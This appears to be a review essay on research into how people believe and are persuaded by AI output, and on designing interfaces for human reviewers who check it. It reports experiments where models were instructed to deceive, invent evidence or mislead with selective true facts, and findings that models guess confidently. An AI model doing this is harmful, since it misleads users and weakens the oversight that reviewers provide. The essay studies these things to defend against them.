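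Even the people who got feedback didn't make full use of it. On a question with two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other answer. After their adviser made four errors in a row, participants in the first experiment rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet most still ended up with its answer on a question they were unsure about.

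The results without feedback are less damning than they first appear, because participants couldn't use their own knowledge to tell whether their adviser was always right or always wrong. Both kinds of adviser agreed with two of the participant's first four answers and disagreed with the other two, and participants had been very confident of all four. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this design may have removed a clue people normally use. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes ask about things they know well and can catch an adviser's mistakes.

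The participants' one clue was the quality of the arguments. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions, they switched to 81% of the true answers it defended but only 48% of the false ones. They seem to have noticed something wrong with the arguments for false answers. But by the fifth question, those who had heard only false arguments trusted the adviser no less than those who had heard only true ones.

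### What a bare assertion does

The one-line hint, which was easy to understand and gave no reasons, is the closest these experiments come to a bare assertion. Among people who got no feedback, fewer than one in five gave up a confident, correct answer because of a hint, while 38% to 48% did so after a conversation. So understanding what was asserted accounts for only part of the AI's influence. The rest came from something the conversation added, such as explanations or replies to objections.

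A Spinozan could say that everyone who read the hint briefly believed it, and most then rejected it because they remembered their own answer. These experiments can't rule that out, because nobody interrupted the participants before they answered.

People relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, and less once they learned that it was wrong. In the first experiment, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. This is consistent with people trusting the adviser until they have evidence against it, as truth-default theory says they do with human speakers.

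People seem to start with a lot of trust in AI but can still gain more, so Jones and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that trust in AI is "lost rather than gained". In the same experiment, the always-correct adviser's success rate rose from 80% to 95% over the first four conversations. In the fourth experiment, an unplanned comparison also suggested that a good record made the AI more persuasive (74% at the start, 90% at the end).

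High initial trust may also be learned rather than a default in the psychological sense. Most people who use chatbots have found them good at school physics, and may reasonably expect another correct answer. The participants' own judgement was a poor alternative, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. They also had no financial stake in their answers. The experiments are therefore as consistent with a learned and fairly sensible trust in AI as with a default to believe it.

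### AI advisers and human advisers

The fourth experiment paired 263 US adults with either GPT-5 or a human adviser, who was another participant given the same instructions to persuade. The adviser was right in all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone learned the correct answers. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before it had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the humans persuaded 50%.

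This doesn't necessarily show greater trust in machines. The researchers didn't tell people what kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. It typed much faster than the human advisers, and its messages were about four times as long. But the AI also had better arguments. The human advisers had to defend randomly assigned answers, whether or not they believed them or knew anything about the subject. Even when defending the right answer, they said something false (for example, that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall") in 35% of conversations, against 5% for the AI.

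A good record raised the AI's success on the fifth question from 55% to 90%, but made no significant difference for humans (45% and 51%). Perhaps people who had heard a human adviser's muddled explanation gave the adviser little credit for turning out to be right. Still, high initial reliance isn't peculiar to AI. In the first conversation, half of the people who disagreed with a human adviser, a stranger they had talked to for a few minutes, gave up an answer they had been confident of.

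### When the truth has an advantage

If people could tell good arguments from bad ones, an AI should persuade more of them when it defends a true answer than when it defends a false one. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't distort this comparison. The AI persuaded 81% of people when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

The truth's advantage grew with people's confidence in their original answer, from about one percentage point among those who were 50% confident to about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of this came from people who were confidently right and hard to talk out of it. Confidence did much less to stop people from giving up a wrong answer. With one-line hints, the truth had no advantage, which suggests that people needed to hear the argument before they could find fault with it.

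Some of the advantage may have come from the AI conceding when it had to defend a falsehood. It did so in 8% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it had to defend the truth. When Jones and colleagues left out the concessions, the overall advantage was no longer quite statistically significant, though its link with confidence remained. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that produced the most concessions.

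Knowledge helped people resist falsehoods, as it did with Richter and colleagues' statements about soap. But people mostly consult an AI about things they are unsure of, and in these experiments truth had almost no advantage over falsehood when people were unsure.

### Detail and confidence

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the length and confidence of wrong AI answers affect what people believe. 304 US adults rated 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100. They then read an AI response and could change their rating.

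The brief responses gave one fact and one source, while the detailed ones gave at least two of each, plus statistics. Each response came in a hedged version with phrases such as "I'm not sure", an emphatic version with words such as "undoubtedly", and a plain version with neither, which was how the model wrote when it wasn't asked for a particular tone.

People moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 13.2 after an emphatic one and 15.6 after a plain one. Detail added an estimated 3.7 points. Plain and detailed responses also made people more likely to switch sides, but emphatic ones did no better than hedged ones. Wu and colleagues compared the plain and emphatic versions with the hedged one rather than with each other, so it isn't certain that emphasis is worse than plain assertion. But a model doesn't seem to need emphatic language to persuade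 people, since its ordinary style works at least as well.

People can be persuaded by detail without accepting everything they understand. The detailed responses contained more evidence, so it was reasonable to give them more weight, at least if the evidence was real. The AI's factual answers in this experiment were always correct, so the results don't show how people respond to a detailed falsehood. They do show that hedging made people less willing to follow correct answers.

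People were also far from accepting everything they read. They were right about 63% of the factual claims before seeing the AI's correct answers and about 80% afterwards, so they were still wrong about a fifth. In 19% of trials, their beliefs moved away from the AI's position. Some of this was misunderstanding, since people misreported which side the AI was on in about one trial in ten. Measured against the position they thought the AI had taken, their beliefs moved away in only 12% of trials.

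### Health claims from a chatbot, an article and a forum

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* compares how credible health claims seem in a ChatGPT conversation, an online article or a forum post. In the experiment, 405 people in Poland saw screenshots of two true and two false claims in these formats and rated their credibility from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible). One false claim promoted urine therapy, and the other said that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need drugs.

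| Format | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| Chatbot conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

People found false claims more credible from the chatbot than from the article, and even more credible from the forum. For true claims, the format made no significant difference. Overall, the chatbot had no significant advantage over the article. Frequent chatbot users trusted the chatbot's claims no more than people who rarely used chatbots.

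The researchers suggest that fluent, conversational text may make errors harder to notice. But they matched the texts closely in content and length, so fluency probably doesn't explain much. The formats also differed in other ways. The article had a photograph, and the forum post came from a user whose name suggested medical expertise. There were only two false claims, so an oddity in how one of them looked on the page could also have affected the averages.

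The researchers gave participants no distracting task or time limit, so they didn't test Gilbert's model, but participants didn't seem credulous. In every format, their average rating was near the middle of the scale for true claims and below the middle for false ones.

### Users' confidence and models' accuracy

A person can rely heavily on a chatbot without harm if they know when it is likely to be right, but several studies suggest that people are poor at judging this. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that users consistently overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both problems shrank when the researchers reworded the answers to reflect how confident the model was. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023),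 people checked claims with the help of AI explanations or retrieved evidence. When they reached the wrong verdict, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI's answer without an explanation or sources agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people could answer, so the wrong answers were probably often the intuitive ones, and the gap doesn't mean that people generally prefer wrong answers.

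AI answers seem to mislead people partly because they are easy to understand. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several said the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

People react strongly once they learn whether an answer was right. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) studied labels that indicate how reliable a chatbot's answer is. Willingness to use the chatbot again averaged 3.58 after a correct answer and 1.76 after an incorrect one, and the type of label made no significant difference. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people seem willing to adjust their trust, but they need to find out that the answer was wrong.

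### How often models guess

A model's confidence would be a useful guide if it were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models assign nearly the same confidence to their correct and incorrect answers. Models also assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own rather than the user's.

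The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they could have admitted that they didn't know. Its factual knowledge test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share it got wrong, rather than answered partially or not at all. In November 2026, this share was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis. The share was much lower for two Google models, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

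The guessing rate leaves out every question a model got right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. The test also gives a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon 54. Combined with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Claude answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly, while Gemini answered about 59% correctly and 5% incorrectly. Leaving aside partial answers, about 21% of what Claude asserted was wrong, against 7% for Gemini, even though Claude answered more questions correctly. The questions are hard, and the latest version of the test dropped those that had become too easy, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower.

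These figures help explain why fluency is a poor cue to whether an AI's answer is right. People who don't know something often hesitate or become vague, so a clear, specific answer is some evidence that the speaker knows. A language model can produce a clear, specific sentence whether or not it knows the answer. Suppose 79% of a model's answers are right, as in the example of Claude, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. The chance that a smooth answer is right is then still 79%. If wrong answers were only half as likely as right ones to read smoothly, the chance would rise to 88%. Readers who treat smoothness as a sign of truth are assuming something like the second case, when the first is probably much closer to reality. They would learn more from knowing how often that particular model guesses.

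## How conversational AI changes minds

A chatbot trying to persuade someone usually gives facts, answers objections and continues the discussion rather than just asserting its conclusion, and people often end up closer to its position. Automatic acceptance, trust in the source and convincing reasons could each explain this shift, but these explanations lead to different predictions about what should persuade people and how long the effect should last.

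| | Automatic acceptance | Trust in the source | Convincing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and evidence | A bare claim should persuade as soon as people understand it | A bare claim should persuade, and detail should help only by making the source seem expert | Relevant evidence should persuade much more than a bare claim |
| A label naming the author | Should make no difference at first | Should matter if people trust one author more than another | Should matter little, because the argument is the same |
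| Durability | The belief should last unless people make the effort to reject it | The belief should weaken if the source loses credibility | The belief should weaken if people forget the reasons or someone refutes them |

The predictions sometimes overlap. For example, a Spinozan would also expect a long message to persuade more than a short one, because it contains more statements to accept. The most useful comparisons vary either the reasons given for the same conclusion or the source of the same reasons.

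### More facts, more persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The discussions averaged about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

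The leading models shifted people's views by about 9 to 12 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted them by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 9. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

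In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, strategies that produced more checkable claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. But the researchers randomised the AI's instructions rather than the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy replies, such as an air of expertise, may have contributed.

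Most of the claims (81%) passed an automated fact-check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In those conversations, the AI made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

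The false claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than the true ones. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up also didn't significantly change how persuasive it was, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A likely explanation for the overall pattern is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones.

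### Competing with debaters and canvassers

If AI persuades by supplying a lot of information quickly, it should have an advantage even over very skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, all working by text message. They included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

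| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was not significant. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would add only about half a point, which is too little for this experiment to detect, so the result doesn't count against the idea that information persuades.

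In a more informative test, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

General trust in AI can't easily explain this, because people were talking to an AI in both versions. But shorter, slower replies might have made the AI seem less expert or more human. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, as one would expect if knowledge helps people find fault with claims.

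In the final experiment, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

### Into and out of conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI that persuades with evidence does better when it is right. The four experiments included 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. An AI then argued either for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. According to an automated fact-check, about 91% of the theories in the first three experiments were false.

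In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief.

| Experiment | Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Second | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Third | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Fourth | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
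| Fourth | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Fourth | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Fourth | GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – |

In the first two experiments, the AI was on average about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. But in the first experiment, large shifts were more common with debunking. 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting the theory, perhaps because it agreed with a suspicion they already had.

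Telling the AI to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by more than half but left debunking about as effective as before. This was partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. GPT-5.2 mostly did the same even without that instruction, which explains why belief fell when GPT-5.2 was supposed to raise it.

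Even when the AI argued for the theory as instructed, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model. It made about the same number of checkable claims per conversation in all three GPT-4o experiments, so the number of claims can't explain the drop. The content of the claims mattered, and accurate claims apparently made a weaker case for a false theory.

An AI can still mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice known as paltering. In the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. A reader who checked every claim in one of these conversations would find few errors.

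After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. Most corrections work much less well. The drop fits the idea that the first AI's reasons had persuaded people, since belief fell once those reasons were rebutted. But telling participants that the AI might have lied would also have reduced their trust in it, so the two explanations are hard to separate here.

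The correction may not have removed all of the first conversation's influence. People who heard only the case against a theory ended up about 12 or 13 points below their starting point, lower than people who heard the case for it and then the correction. The two conversations had different aims, so the comparison isn't clean, but ending below the starting point doesn't necessarily mean the first conversation had no remaining effect. The researchers also measured belief immediately after the correction, when people were most likely to remember it.

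### Explanations that don't support the verdict

If people are persuaded by reasons, bad reasons should persuade them less. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to rate statements such as news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then called each statement true or false, and people could revise their rating. Some people saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. Both verdicts and explanations could be honest or deceptive.

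A deceptive verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. The verdict alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the combined effect in both cases. Jones and colleagues found that one-line hints changed few people's minds, perhaps because their participants had to give up an answer they were confident of, whereas people often have no firm opinion about a headline.

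A verdict without an explanation could influence people through automatic acceptance or through trust. Trust seems to account for at least some of the effect, because deceptive verdicts had more influence on people who said they trusted the AI. The extra influence of explanations did not depend on trust, which suggests that explanations work differently. However, people rated their trust after the task, so some may have said they trusted the AI because they had just gone along with it.

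Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. For false headlines, the invalid explanations persuaded people less than valid ones, by 0.35 points (p = .02). For true headlines, which the AI labeled false, invalid explanations worked no worse than valid ones. So people seem to sometimes notice gaps in logic. The evidence is thin, because the study used only 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each, and the headlines with invalid explanations may have differed in other ways.

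Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more convincing. Someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest AI agrees, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive AI disagrees.

### Labels that people believed and ignored

A label naming a message's author tells readers about its source without changing its arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert wrote it, and didn't tell a third group who wrote it.

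The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on average, and labels saying who wrote them made no significant difference, even though 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. The "AI" label changed the effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). People also rated the message as equally accurate whoever they thought had written it.

This is what we would expect if the arguments themselves persuaded people. But trust in the source could also explain it, because both labels described the author as an expert, and people may trust an expert AI about as much as a human expert. A label naming a source that people distrust, such as a lobbyist, would be a better test. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies that few people had strong opinions about.

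Labels matter more when the value of the content depends on its source. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found that warning labels on misleading AI-generated images lowered belief in the accompanying claims by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, a label that said only that AI had generated the image lowered belief less. A picture is evidence of an event because a camera recorded it, so learning that AI made the picture removes most of its value. The quality of an argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

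News headlines, like pictures, make a claim without giving reasons. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) reports that people doubted headlines with this label even when they were true.

The findings on conversations are mixed. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes an experiment with 554 people in which talking to an AI reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, more so when people thought they were talking to a human. Gallegos and colleagues cite another study in which labeling the source made no significant difference. The review also describes research in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it.

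### How doubtful claims add up

Reasons and trust probably work together in most of these conversations. When a chatbot cites a statistic, people can judge whether it supports the conclusion, but they usually have to trust that the statistic is accurate. Consistent with this, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further towards its position, whichever side it argued for.

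Because these experiments didn't interrupt participants, they can't rule out automatic acceptance either, but their results don't require it. A reader can be persuaded without fully accepting any of the claims.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks a theory has a 20% chance of being true, and a chatbot offers claims in support of it. The reader is suspicious and treats each claim as only 1.2 times as likely to appear if the theory is true as if it is false. If the reader counts each claim as separate evidence, three claims raise the reader's estimate to 30%, ten to 61%, and 25 to 96%.

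Real people's beliefs shift far less than this, but the example shows why doubting each claim is poor protection against a large number of them. The reader's mistake is to treat the claims as independent evidence. A chatbot instructed to argue for the theory would produce 25 plausible claims whether or not the theory was true, so the fact that it produced them is almost no evidence for the theory. The conspiracy experiments illustrate this, since the same model could argue persuasively in either direction.

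In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to think aloud while reading deceptive AI arguments. The readers often went along with the overall story because it seemed plausible, even when they distrusted particular details. In the main study, with 602 people, those who knew little about a topic changed their opinions especially far when the AI distorted information about it.

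Persuasive AI would therefore be almost as risky if the strong claim were false. People who can suspend judgement on a single sentence about armadillos may be unable to check two dozen specific claims about immigration or vaccines in nine minutes. If they disregarded all of the claims, they would also disregard the true ones.

### Outside the experiments

AI probably persuades people less in everyday life than in these experiments. A shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale may not change how someone votes, and if about 40% of the effect survives for a month, only 3 or 4 points remain. The experimental conditions also favoured persuasion, since Costello and colleagues excluded anyone with a firm opinion, and Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that people rarely discuss.

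Paid participants also give a chatbot more attention than most political messages get. This objection has some force, but participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average. Outside an experiment, people have to choose to talk to a chatbot about politics, and those who distrust it can stop. AI-written posts can reach people who haven't made that choice, but the paraphrased campaign messages that Dash and colleagues tested didn't significantly increase belief across their whole sample.

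Other experiments have found less benefit from conversation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither messages tailored to the reader nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. People may also resist arguments that appeal to values they don't share. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), chatbots presented the same facts about US defence spending with different moral emphases. The chatbots shifted people's preferences on average, but over half of the liberals who talked to the one that favoured more spending kept or hardened their original view. The study covered a single issue, and 178 of the 514 people it recruited didn't finish, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

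However, small average effects can matter in a close election, and the effects persist when people are thinking about a real one. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the think tank AEI, describes experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections in which a chatbot shifted people by about 10 points. Averages also may not show how many people switched sides. In the comparison with human experts, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, against 24% to 34% of those who had talked to a human.

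People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant, even though both models raised private belief by more than 20 points. The posts were hypothetical, but if people behave the same way online, AI-promoted conspiracy theories may spread less than the changes in belief suggest. These theories would also be harder to notice, because new believers would often keep quiet about them.

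## Designing interfaces for people who check AI output

A person who reviews AI output has to approve each claim, reject it or escalate it to someone else, often with little time and no answer key. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong and then interpret them. Reviewers can err by approving a falsehood or by rejecting a truth. Someone who simply becomes more suspicious will approve fewer falsehoods but reject more truths, so a better oversight interface has to do more than make people suspicious.

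According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), automated monitors do most of the reviewing of AI research and development, and less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity goes to dedicated human safety review. The monitors pass on what looks like a problem, so the cases that reach human reviewers are probably difficult.

Some recommendations for helping people check AI output come from experiments with such output. Others are informed guesses, extrapolated from experiments on memory for true and false sentences.

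| Design choice | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An "unsure" answer that escalates | Extrapolated from memory experiments; AI advice may stop people from using it | Second reviewers |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict | Direct tests, mixed results | Effort, and some good advice ignored |
| Less hurry and fewer interruptions | Direct tests of hurry; interruptions extrapolated from memory experiments | Fewer claims reviewed per hour |
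| Stating what is true instead of only "false" | Extrapolated from memory experiments | Someone has to find the truth |
| Evidence instead of explanations | Direct tests, mostly favourable | Reading time |
| Feedback on past decisions | Direct tests, favourable | Someone has to establish the right answers |
| Planted errors | Used with AI output to measure reviewers; little evidence that they improve them | Time spent on artificial cases |
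| Two AI systems arguing opposite sides | Direct tests, mixed results | Several minutes per claim |

### An "unsure" answer that escalates

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 claims, of which 20 are false. She correctly settles 60% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, which leaves 40 she is unsure about, eight of them false. If the form offers only "true" and "false", she has to guess. If she guesses "true" 80% of the time, she accepts 6.4 false claims and rejects 6.4 true ones on average.

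Now suppose the form has an "unsure" button, and she uses it for three quarters of the claims she can't settle. She escalates 30 claims and guesses on the other ten, two of which are false. On average, only 1.6 false claims pass, but the 30 she escalated need a second look. The table adds two variations.

| What she does with the 40 unsettled claims | False claims passed | True claims rejected | Claims escalated |
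|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses "true" on 80% | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Guesses "true" on 50% | 4.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| Escalates three quarters, guesses "true" on 80% of the rest | 1.6 | 1.6 | 30 |
| Escalates one tenth, guesses "true" on 80% of the rest | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 |

Telling her to be more sceptical is a poor substitute for the button. As the second row shows, it stops 2.4 more false claims but loses 9.6 true ones.

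The 30 claims she escalates with the button include six false ones, which a second reviewer still has to catch. If that reviewer is exactly as good as the first and has to guess when stuck, another 1.9 false claims will get through, for a total of 3.5. The real figure could be higher, because a claim that is hard for one reviewer may well be hard for the next.

In Street and Kingstone's experiment, where people judged speakers on video, an "unsure" option removed most of the lean towards answering "truth". But people may be reluctant to use such an option when an AI has given them an answer. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. People could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model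 nearly always got wrong, so following its advice usually meant answering wrongly.

In one of the five experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI, and 3% when they could ask for its answer. In another, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%. Access to AI also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. When people with AI access stood to gain or lose ten cents on each answer and saw a reminder before every question, the share they declined rose only from 2% to 8%.

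These people were answering questions, whereas a reviewer's job is to doubt, so reviewers may be more willing to admit they don't know. But the last row of the table may be closer to practice than the third row.

An interface could ask the reviewer how confident she is and escalate any judgment below a threshold, without waiting for her to press a button. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that people's judgments were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. People were that confident in only 28% of their judgments, so this threshold would send nearly three quarters of the work to someone else.

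Designers can also use the AI's own confidence to choose which claims people check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of confidence. The fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced its verdicts on the 280 least certain sentences with the majority vote of human raters, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

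All these schemes create a queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models what happens when the queue gets long. Every minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays all the others, so it makes sense to check only the most suspicious drafts, even if risky drafts have become more common. This is a mathematical result rather than an observation of real reviewers, but it suggests that adding an "unsure" button without adding staff could make the second review cursory.

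### Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict

A reviewer can't judge a claim without reading it, but the interface can hide the AI's verdict, confidence and reasons until she has recorded her own view. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think at the moment they decide. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose long before Buçinca and colleagues tested whether such features reduce overreliance on AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

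In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

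| | No AI | Advice straight away | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions helped when the AI was wrong, but people did better still with no AI at all. Across all the questions, forcing made little difference (57% right with it, 56% without), so people must have done worse when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points. People also found the system more complex with forcing. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no special reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

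Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy hard thinking, and Buçinca and colleagues had also found a clearer benefit among people who do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable to forcing functions, but cautions that most research on combining human and AI judgments used weak models and artificial prediction tasks.

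People can commit to an answer and still abandon it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, all the participants answered first, and many still gave in to an adviser that was always wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts who had made their own estimates then moved about halfway towards the AI's. That may have been reasonable, because averaging two equally good estimates usually gives a better one. Moving halfway is too far only if the AI's estimates are clearly worse than the experts' own.

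People who think longer do not necessarily use advice better. In an experiment in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision, but this had only a weak effect on how well they used the AI's advice.

Deciding first is therefore most worthwhile where accepting a false claim does much more harm than rejecting a true one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) points out that too much disruption adds to people's cognitive load, so having them decide first on every claim could backfire.

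### Time pressure, interruptions and effort

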